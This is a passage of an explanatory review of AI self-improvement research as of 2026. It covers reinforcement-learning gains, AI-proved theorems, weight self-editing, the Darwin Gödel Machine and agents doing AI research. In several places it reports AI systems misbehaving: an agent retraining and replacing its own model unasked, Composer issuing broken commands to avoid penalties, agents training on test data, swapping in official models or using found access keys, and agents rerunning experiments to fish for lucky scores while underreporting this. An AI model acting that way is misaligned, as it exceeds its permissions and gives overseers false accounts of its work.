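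Other researchers found new abilities after longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also fits this pattern, since reinforcement learning on partly trained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school arithmetic.

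The clearest recent case comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), whose 27-billion-weight model turns descriptions of programs into conditions that a computer can test. Of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that its starting model did not solve within 256 attempts, while the starting model solved only 1 that the trained model did not. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more tries. The agent trained in *KARL* (2026), which searches for information over many steps, did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen, though sixteen is a small number by the standards of this debate.

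The form of the reward also matters. In one experiment from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially did about 0.5% of the time. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve this rate, but rewarding partial progress raised it to nearly 50%. By Yue's measure, even this gain is not a new ability, since the original model would probably produce the quotation at least once in 256 attempts.

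A little outside help can get a model to its first success on problems it never solves alone. Cai and colleagues gave their models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems in each of three rounds, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. This is a poor example of self-improvement because the solutions came from a teacher, but few of them were needed.

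Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which parts of a model's answers account for the gain from training. Training had raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, about 4% of the time. Accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model tended to, recovered 35%. So the untrained model could already do most of the reasoning but lacked a few decisions about its direction. Given 256 attempts, the untrained model with token substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

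As of late 2026 the dispute remains open, although the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Short training on mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and Xu and colleagues found little beyond this effect in their audit of self-training. Longer training, weaker starting models, more detailed rewards and tasks with many steps have all produced gains that repeated sampling did not match at the numbers of attempts tested. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. The leading companies train far larger models for far longer and don't publish comparable curves.

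### Mathematics in 2026

New theorems directly test the sceptical argument's conclusion, because their proofs could not have been in the training data. In May, an OpenAI model produced what Quanta Magazine (2026) considers the first historically significant such theorem, disproving a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the model was general-purpose and had not been built specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

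The model used number theory to build a better arrangement of points. According to the mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, to find it a human would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to assume Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving the problem into other number systems, and familiarity with a specialised branch of number theory. Human mathematicians checked and shortened the proof, and others substantially improved the result within weeks. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews concluded more sceptically that the model had cleverly combined existing ideas without inventing a new technique.

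That reading became harder to sustain in the autumn, when AI systems settled three much larger problems.

| | Local smoothing | Unique Games | VP ≠ VNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who posed it | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | Subhash Khot, 2002 | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s |
| Earlier human progress | Proved in two dimensions, 2019 | About halfway by 2018 | Proved for restricted kinds of calculation |
| Whose models proved it | OpenAI's, October 2026 | OpenAI's, October 2026 | Anthropic's, then OpenAI's, November 2026 |
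| Outside check | Lean | Lean | Lean, for both proofs |

The local smoothing conjecture concerns waves, which can focus sharply but only briefly. Its proof in every dimension also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in all directions. When Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, a colleague quoted in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) called it "a once-in-a-century kind of result". The AI proof covering all the other dimensions followed about a year and a half later.

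The Unique Games Conjecture is about colouring the points of a network in which each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. The conjecture is that even when some colouring satisfies almost all the rules, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny share of them is intractable. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) recounts how Irit Dinur, Khot and others got partway to a proof. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, described the AI proof in his October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. This is one expert's judgement, but it contradicts the idea that models only recombine what people have done.

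VP ≠ VNP is about two sums computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table is easy to compute because the minus signs allow shortcuts. The AI proofs, which Aaronson discussed in his November post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, show that no method can compute the permanent using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

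People supplied the three problems, the definitions and decades of partial results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for ten earlier results released in the summer, the model produced the arguments, and the company's staff helped write the papers and translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean certified the local smoothing proof after the model had found it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the model produced the final version on 18 October and the Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI then left it to mathematicians to explain the result.

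Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake in translating the claim into Lean would produce a true theorem about the wrong thing, and only a human reader would notice. Descriptions can also overstate what was proved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI's published argument about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was narrower than its announcement had implied.

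The successes also don't show how often the models fail. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried other major problems without success. The company's mathematical advisers want AI companies to disclose how they choose their problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

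The claim about what people know collectively still fails. The strongest counterexample may be the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most computer scientists believed and hundreds of papers relied on. Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT* reports that in October an OpenAI model disproved it with a faster algorithm for a basic problem in logic, and that the proof has a Lean version. A system that only matched expert opinion would have given the opposite answer.

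Zenil and colleagues accept the proofs but reply that leading systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models, because they also build and test explicit programs and rules. On that view, the theorems show what a model can do when it learns by more than imitation. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the sceptical argument to purely statistical models, which no leading company relies on.

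### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton want to extend the same approach far beyond mathematics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data can make a system competent at many things, but that useful human data is running out and does not contain discoveries beyond current human understanding. They think agents should instead learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the consequences. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

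Silver and Sutton's case depends on where the reward comes from. An agent can learn that a plan an expert dislikes would have worked better only if its reward comes from the results of carrying plans out, rather than from the expert's opinion on reading them. They suggest using measurements such as heart rate, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. A person would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and occasionally say whether things were going well, and the system would learn which measurements to pursue.

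Sceptics reply that success in checkable fields does not guarantee success elsewhere. Heart rate, for example, is easy to measure, but an agent that tried hard enough to lower it might harm the user's health. Silver and Sutton rely on the user's feedback to correct such errors. This brings back the human judgement they wanted to avoid, although the user now judges results instead of proposals. Real-world results also could not supply anything like 100 million trials.

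Some skills learned in subjects where answers are easy to check could transfer to subjects where they are harder to check. In Absolute Zero, skill learned from code transferred to mathematics, but both subjects have exact answers. The mathematical results show that human knowledge does not generally limit what these models can find. It is still unclear whether an outside check can confirm a model's findings in subjects such as medicine or business strategy.

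### Exceeding human knowledge and improving oneself

A model can exceed human knowledge without improving itself. Proving the local smoothing conjecture did not change the model's weights or make it better at training a successor. OpenAI could add the proof to its next training collection, but one proof among trillions of words would change little. When OpenAI explained how it had found its Navier–Stokes proof, it pointed to a new, better internal model that it had been training since 28 August. It did not suggest that proving a theorem had improved that model.

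Conversely, an AI system could speed up the training of its successor using only published methods that the engineers had not had time to try. This would improve the process that makes new models without going beyond human knowledge.

Absolute Zero comes closer to self-improvement than the theorems do, because training changes both the model that sets the problems and the one that solves them. The model got better at programming, but like AlphaZero it learned by a fixed procedure that people had written, and nobody gave it the code for that procedure.

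## Systems that change their own weights or code

Several research teams have given a language model some control over the procedure that changes it. Their experiments test the sceptical claim that a model cannot improve itself because something outside it must change its weights. The AI researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made a similar complaint in March 2026. According to *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* in The Indian Express, they argue that models stop learning once released, so human experts have to collect new data, design new training and rebuild any model that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

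The sceptical claim conflates three questions: who decides on a change, who makes it, and who judges the result. In ordinary training, engineers decide on a change, a program makes it, and the engineers choose the tests used to judge the result. Who makes the change matters least, because an agent can start a training program as easily as an engineer can. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent that, without being told to train anything, retrained and replaced the open model used by both the application and future copies of the agent during a routine maintenance job.

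Who does the judging matters more. Yang and colleagues still count a system as self-improving if it uses separate verifiers or even teacher models, as long as the process runs automatically once started.

### Direct edits to the weights

The most literal counterexample to the claim is *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to practice math problems. The model could read and overwrite the weights of a copy of itself in a Python session, and it had 20 chances to run the original or the edited copy. The software blocked every ordinary training method, so the model had to work out each change itself.

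In one session, about 80% of the model's practice answers had hit the length limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. The model compared the network's internal activity during finished and unfinished answers and found a direction, u, along which the two differed. It then replaced two tables of weights in an early layer, each written W here, with

W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This weakens by 5% whatever the layer writes along that direction. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

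Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions in which the model saw the result of one test on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit its edit. It submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit, which raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of one type, took accuracy to 63.8%.

The model chose the change and wrote the code to make it, and the results were judged on problems with known answers. People also supplied the tools, an initial report on how the model's answers failed, and the goal of reducing that failure. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The experiment therefore did not test whether an edited model would make better edits, as Good's argument requires.

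Smaller models from the same family did badly. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights and eventually withdrew. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The successful edits mostly helped the model stop and give an answer it could already reach. An earlier experiment at MIT, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited much smaller models, suggests this kind of gain has limits. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a model that kept repeating itself, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The best edit to another small model, which rarely repeated itself, raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra could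 probably do this only because its training data included earlier experiments by people.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

A less direct approach leaves the arithmetic to a standard training program and lets the model choose what goes into it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system of this kind called SEAL. In its main experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had to absorb facts from short passages:

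1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. The notes are its "self-edit".
2. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the notes.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes the reward for the notes.
4. The model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. Software keeps the best set for each passage and trains the model to write notes like those.

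Steps 1 to 3 form an inner loop that changes the model's stored information, and step 4 is an outer loop that changes how the model writes notes. Adam Zweiger, quoted by MIT News, compares the notes to a student's study sheet. The outer loop takes a lot of computation because the software has to train and test a copy of the model to score each set of notes. With three trials per set, one round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end chips.

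The team ran two rounds and then tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

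The model's notes ended up slightly more useful to it than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But most of the benefit in the 200-passage test came from having notes at all, and the outer loop added only 2.8 points. The model's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds. Zweiger and colleagues found diminishing returns after that, perhaps because the model had settled on a style of short, simple facts.

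In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, such as whether to add rotated or flipped copies of the examples, how large each adjustment to the weights should be, and how many times to go through the data. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% afterwards. A configuration designed by people scored 100%, but the researchers had picked puzzles that it could solve. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each.

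When the team updated the SEAL model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell but did not collapse. The reward did not penalise forgetting.

People fixed most of SEAL's process in advance, including the request for notes, the training program and the questions that determined the reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL restricts it to training data and settings. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write the test questions while it still has access to the passage. That would remove the need for human-written questions, but if the model misread the passage, the same mistake could enter both the notes and the test.

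### Self-Developing: a model that writes the method

SEAL's model chose the training material, but people had written the training method. *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2024) had a model write the improvement method itself, but only for model merging, which combines the weights of several related models without further training.

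The starting model, M₀, had 7 billion weights. Three other models, C₁, C₂ and C₃, came from the same family but had different specialities, such as mathematics or science. Subtracting M₀ from each gives three lists of differences, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃. A merging algorithm f combines these lists into one and adds the result to the starting model:

new model = M₀ + f(τ₁, τ₂, τ₃)

The simplest f is a weighted average. In each of three rounds, a copy of M₀ wrote 3,000 candidate merging algorithms, and typically only 100 to 300 of them ran without errors. Software used each working algorithm to build a merged model and scored that model on a small set of mathematics problems. The copy of M₀ then trained to prefer the top 3% of its algorithms to the bottom 10%.

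On a test of school arithmetic, the best merged model scored 76.1%, compared with 70.1% for M₀ and 71.9% for the best of three human-designed methods. This comparison somewhat overstates the new algorithms' advantage, because the team tested 15 finalists and reported the top three. On harder problems, the best new algorithm tied with the best human-designed one at 8.5%.

The algorithm writer learned from its own results, which makes this system closer to what Good's argument describes than one that only gets better at arithmetic. But Ishibashi and colleagues always applied the algorithms to the original M₀, and no merged model became the writer. People also chose merging as the way to improve the model, supplied the other three models, and fixed the tests and the writer's training procedure. Merging can only recombine what the four models had already learned, and three rounds are too few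 to show whether the gains would have continued.

### Learning after release

These were laboratory experiments. A model in everyday use would need to keep learning for months, and the main obstacle is the forgetting that affected SEAL. Test-time training partly avoids this because its changes usually last for only one question or session. Chen and colleagues describe newer systems that try to make such changes last, including some with a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the weights.

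Learning that accumulates in this way is called continual learning. In the test set by *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model trains on 20 facts, one after another, and after each update it must still be able to use all the earlier ones. A method that works well for a single fact can fail this test because each update acts on weights that previous updates have already altered.

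IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three main ways to limit forgetting: mixing old material into the new training, restricting changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, and adding new capacity for new skills. It also describes Google's experimental Hope model, which updates some parts of the network quickly and others slowly. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says this may reduce forgetting but does not solve it.

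Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected the problem to remain unsolved for years, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Continual learning would also undermine tests done on a fixed version of the model, even if the model forgot nothing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that test reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights.

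As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a widely used language model that decides on and carries out its own weight changes. The nearest case may be Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version before release. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

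Composer's weights therefore change because of its own work, but the company designed the rewards, runs the training and sets the conditions for release. The company also has to correct the training when Composer exploits it. At first the software ignored any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues changed the rewards to stop both behaviors.

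### The Gödel machine and why its proofs are out of reach

A system can also improve by rewriting its code while its weights stay fixed. The best-known theoretical design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a numerical measure of how well it achieves its goals.

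The design is attractive because every change would be an improvement if the machine's assumptions were true. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that nobody found a feasible way to build such a system before capable language-model agents appeared, and the agents that followed no longer required proof that a change was an improvement.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explain why it is hard to prove that a change will help, using the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on how the underlying model uses it, and a tool that suits one setting may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need a precise description of how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool, and of every task users will give the agent.

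AI systems that prove famous conjectures don't remove this difficulty, because a mathematical conjecture comes with exact definitions, while no set of axioms describes future software bugs. Proofs remain practical for narrower claims, such as that a faster version of a program always gives the same output as the old one, but these claims cover only a small part of what makes an agent better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

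Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with trial and error. Their system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and a simple scaffold. The scaffold has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
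2. The parent examines records of its past attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it still works, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents added more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best one. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount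 in language model fees.

The improvements carried over to a newer model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude model used during the search, the original scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, so later improvements could not help with further changes. Its gains soon tapered off, which is some of the most direct evidence that an improved system can be better at making the next improvement. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents.

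Yet the system modified only its scaffold. People chose the model, the tests, the rules of the archive and the method of selecting parents, and these stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because both are programming tasks, but it would not hold for a system that wrote poetry. They leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. On SWE-bench, their best agent roughly matched the best open agent designed by people, but scored below the best commercial ones.

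Some of the gain probably came from the extra computation used to make several attempts at each task. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 34 ways to use extra computation on an answer, in which the largest gain was 7.1 points and took about 20 times as much computation. They think much of the progress in self-changing agents so far comes from better engineering rather than recursive improvement. Models are also poor at writing some parts of a scaffold. In another test Chen and colleagues cite, procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

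Later systems loosen some of the restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that scores well may produce weak descendants. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent can edit the procedure that generates changes, so it can change how it looks for improvements. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which appears in Chen's survey, goes further and lets the evaluator change along with the agents. This addresses the problem of tests becoming too easy, but it gives up the fixed standard that made the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress simple to measure.

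### AlphaEvolve and a gain that fed back into training

None of these scaffolds retrained its underlying model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, did affect the training of the Gemini models it uses, but it did not rewrite their weights or its own scaffold. The models propose changes to a program that people want to improve. Software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further proposals.

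One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved handles large matrix multiplications, a basic operation in training Gemini. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split these calculations into smaller pieces, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so these models helped speed up the training of their successors.

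The two percentages differ because the operation accounts for only a small part of training. A 23% increase in speed cuts its running time by about 19%. For that to save 1% of the total, the operation must have taken about 5% of training time. Even if it took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter.

People chose the program, wrote the test that scored it and put the result into use. The test was an excellent external check, but this kind of success is hard to repeat on the same program because each improvement leaves less wasted time to remove.

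Such gains would compound only if the faster training produced a Gemini model that found the next speed-up sooner. Saving 1% of the training time allows about 1% more training, which would hardly change a model's programming skill. Even ten such savings would shorten training by slightly less than 10%. Later Gemini models may well make AlphaEvolve more effective, but nearly all of that improvement would come from other work on Gemini.

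## Tests of AI agents doing AI research

AlphaEvolve sped up one small part of the work that produces a language model. The rest includes preparing data, inventing training methods, running experiments and deciding which results to trust. An AI system able to do all of this could satisfy Good's condition without editing its own weights or code, because the successor it built would take over the research. Leading AI companies say they are building such automated researchers, and many forecasts of runaway improvement depend on these systems.

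Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. No single test covers all of them, and most cover only a few. The tests also differ in how much people specify in advance. They range from tests that give the agent working code and a score to raise to tests that give it only a research question and leave it to decide what would answer it.

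### Speeding up training code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the original correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

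Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not apply to real-world training. Engineers have usually removed most of the waste from the code behind a large commercial model, so there is far less to gain. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The human figure is harder to interpret, since it covers one working day and a person might get much further in a week.

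*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar test. Three models tried to cut the time needed to train a network on a single chip to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 did best at both the task and gaming its rules.

### Post-training a small model

Post-training is the work that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents could do this work alone. The agent gets a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one target test, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip. It must find its own training data and write its own code. There are 28 combinations of four pretrained models and seven tests, on subjects from competition mathematics to health advice.

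In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a Gemma model to write short programs. Claude wrote a filter to keep the test problems out of the training data and began training on 203,178 examples, but the training timed out after almost six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a software error and trained the model again. The final model solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from none. Claude's model fees were $4.62.

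| Preparation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models alone | 7.5% |
| Post-training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Post-training by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Pretrained models with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Post-training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions from the models' developers | 51.1% |

Rank and colleagues weighted the average so that closing the whole gap between the pretrained model and the official version counts equally on every test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap. However, putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, closed 24%. The agent's entire advantage came from function calling, in which a model writes a valid command to another program. On the other six tests, the agent closed 27% of the gap on average, compared with 28% for the examples.

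The official versions are hard to beat because expert teams used thousands of chip-hours for this kind of post-training. But those teams were training all-round assistants, and agents could sometimes beat the official versions by training for a single task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, submitting the official model as their own work, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a separate model to detect contaminated data and model swaps, and they gave each run it flagged the same score as the untrained model.

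Later systems have improved on the March 2026 results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that add structure to the agent's work, for example by separating planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares systems of this kind with newer general agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks so that a model can learn from agents' attempts and get better at post-training. This is closer to what Good had in mind than a higher score on function calling, because the model is getting better at improving models.

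### A competition against human teams

PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) gave agents several weeks, clusters of chips and a model with 30 billion weights. The agents competed in a public contest run by the chip company Nvidia, in which a model must work out the hidden rule in a puzzle and apply it.

Eight identical agents worked in four rounds. In each round, one agent reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, while the other seven each explored one kind of change, such as a different mix of data. Another agent then used the results to plan the next round. The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

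People had written and checked the starting code, including the data pipeline and the evaluation, and every round began from that version. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that handed work to one another like members of a human team, but errors accumulated and the design failed.

Shi and colleagues attach more importance to a change of strategy than to the final score. In later rounds the agents raised their internal test score to a record 0.93–0.94, while their score on the competition leaderboard stayed at 0.84–0.85. The planning agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery. The agent did draw the right conclusion from the gap, but the term seems generous because people had already told it, in its permanent instructions, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch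 the gap between the two scores.

### A set problem with a free choice of method

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a research problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise the training of a stronger one? The agents had to find a method themselves. The measure of success was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a method that produced a model with 70% accuracy would recover half the gap.

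Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined working hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. Agents may not need to, because they cost about $22.50 an hour and a company can run many of them at once.

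People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The score measured how well methods worked in the experiment but not whether they would work elsewhere, which is what matters to a company that wants to build a better model.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent something comparable to a recent human discovery. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, as the discovery. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each was given 3,000 chip-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

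On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. It achieved 15% at similar running times, counting only the changes the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. On average, the best of ten identical runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Anyone who used these agents for research would have to check each result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

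By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch could still test whether these models could implement the method, but not whether they would have invented it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the full text, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

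Epoch held the agents to a high standard by comparing them with a successful paper, since most research projects produce nothing as good. A typical human team with 3,000 chip-hours might well have fallen short too, but the test had no human group, so we don't know how often that would happen.

### Writing a publishable paper

AI systems had already produced papers that passed peer review. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence that AI can do research, because a developer can submit many papers and publicise the ones that get in, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter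 of the decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, further credit for experiments, and open internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were conference reviewers.

The agents set up the computers, ran the experiments and wrote the papers without help, and their initial proposals closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The human authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk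 open-ended AI research assignment*, one reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

The agents also had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Dozens of rounds of self-review never produced an acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the existing findings, and they didn't see that the criticism called for a different experiment.

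### Tests of research judgement

Deciding how to respond to such criticism is part of research judgement, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. Epoch has tested this skill in AI models using its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria.

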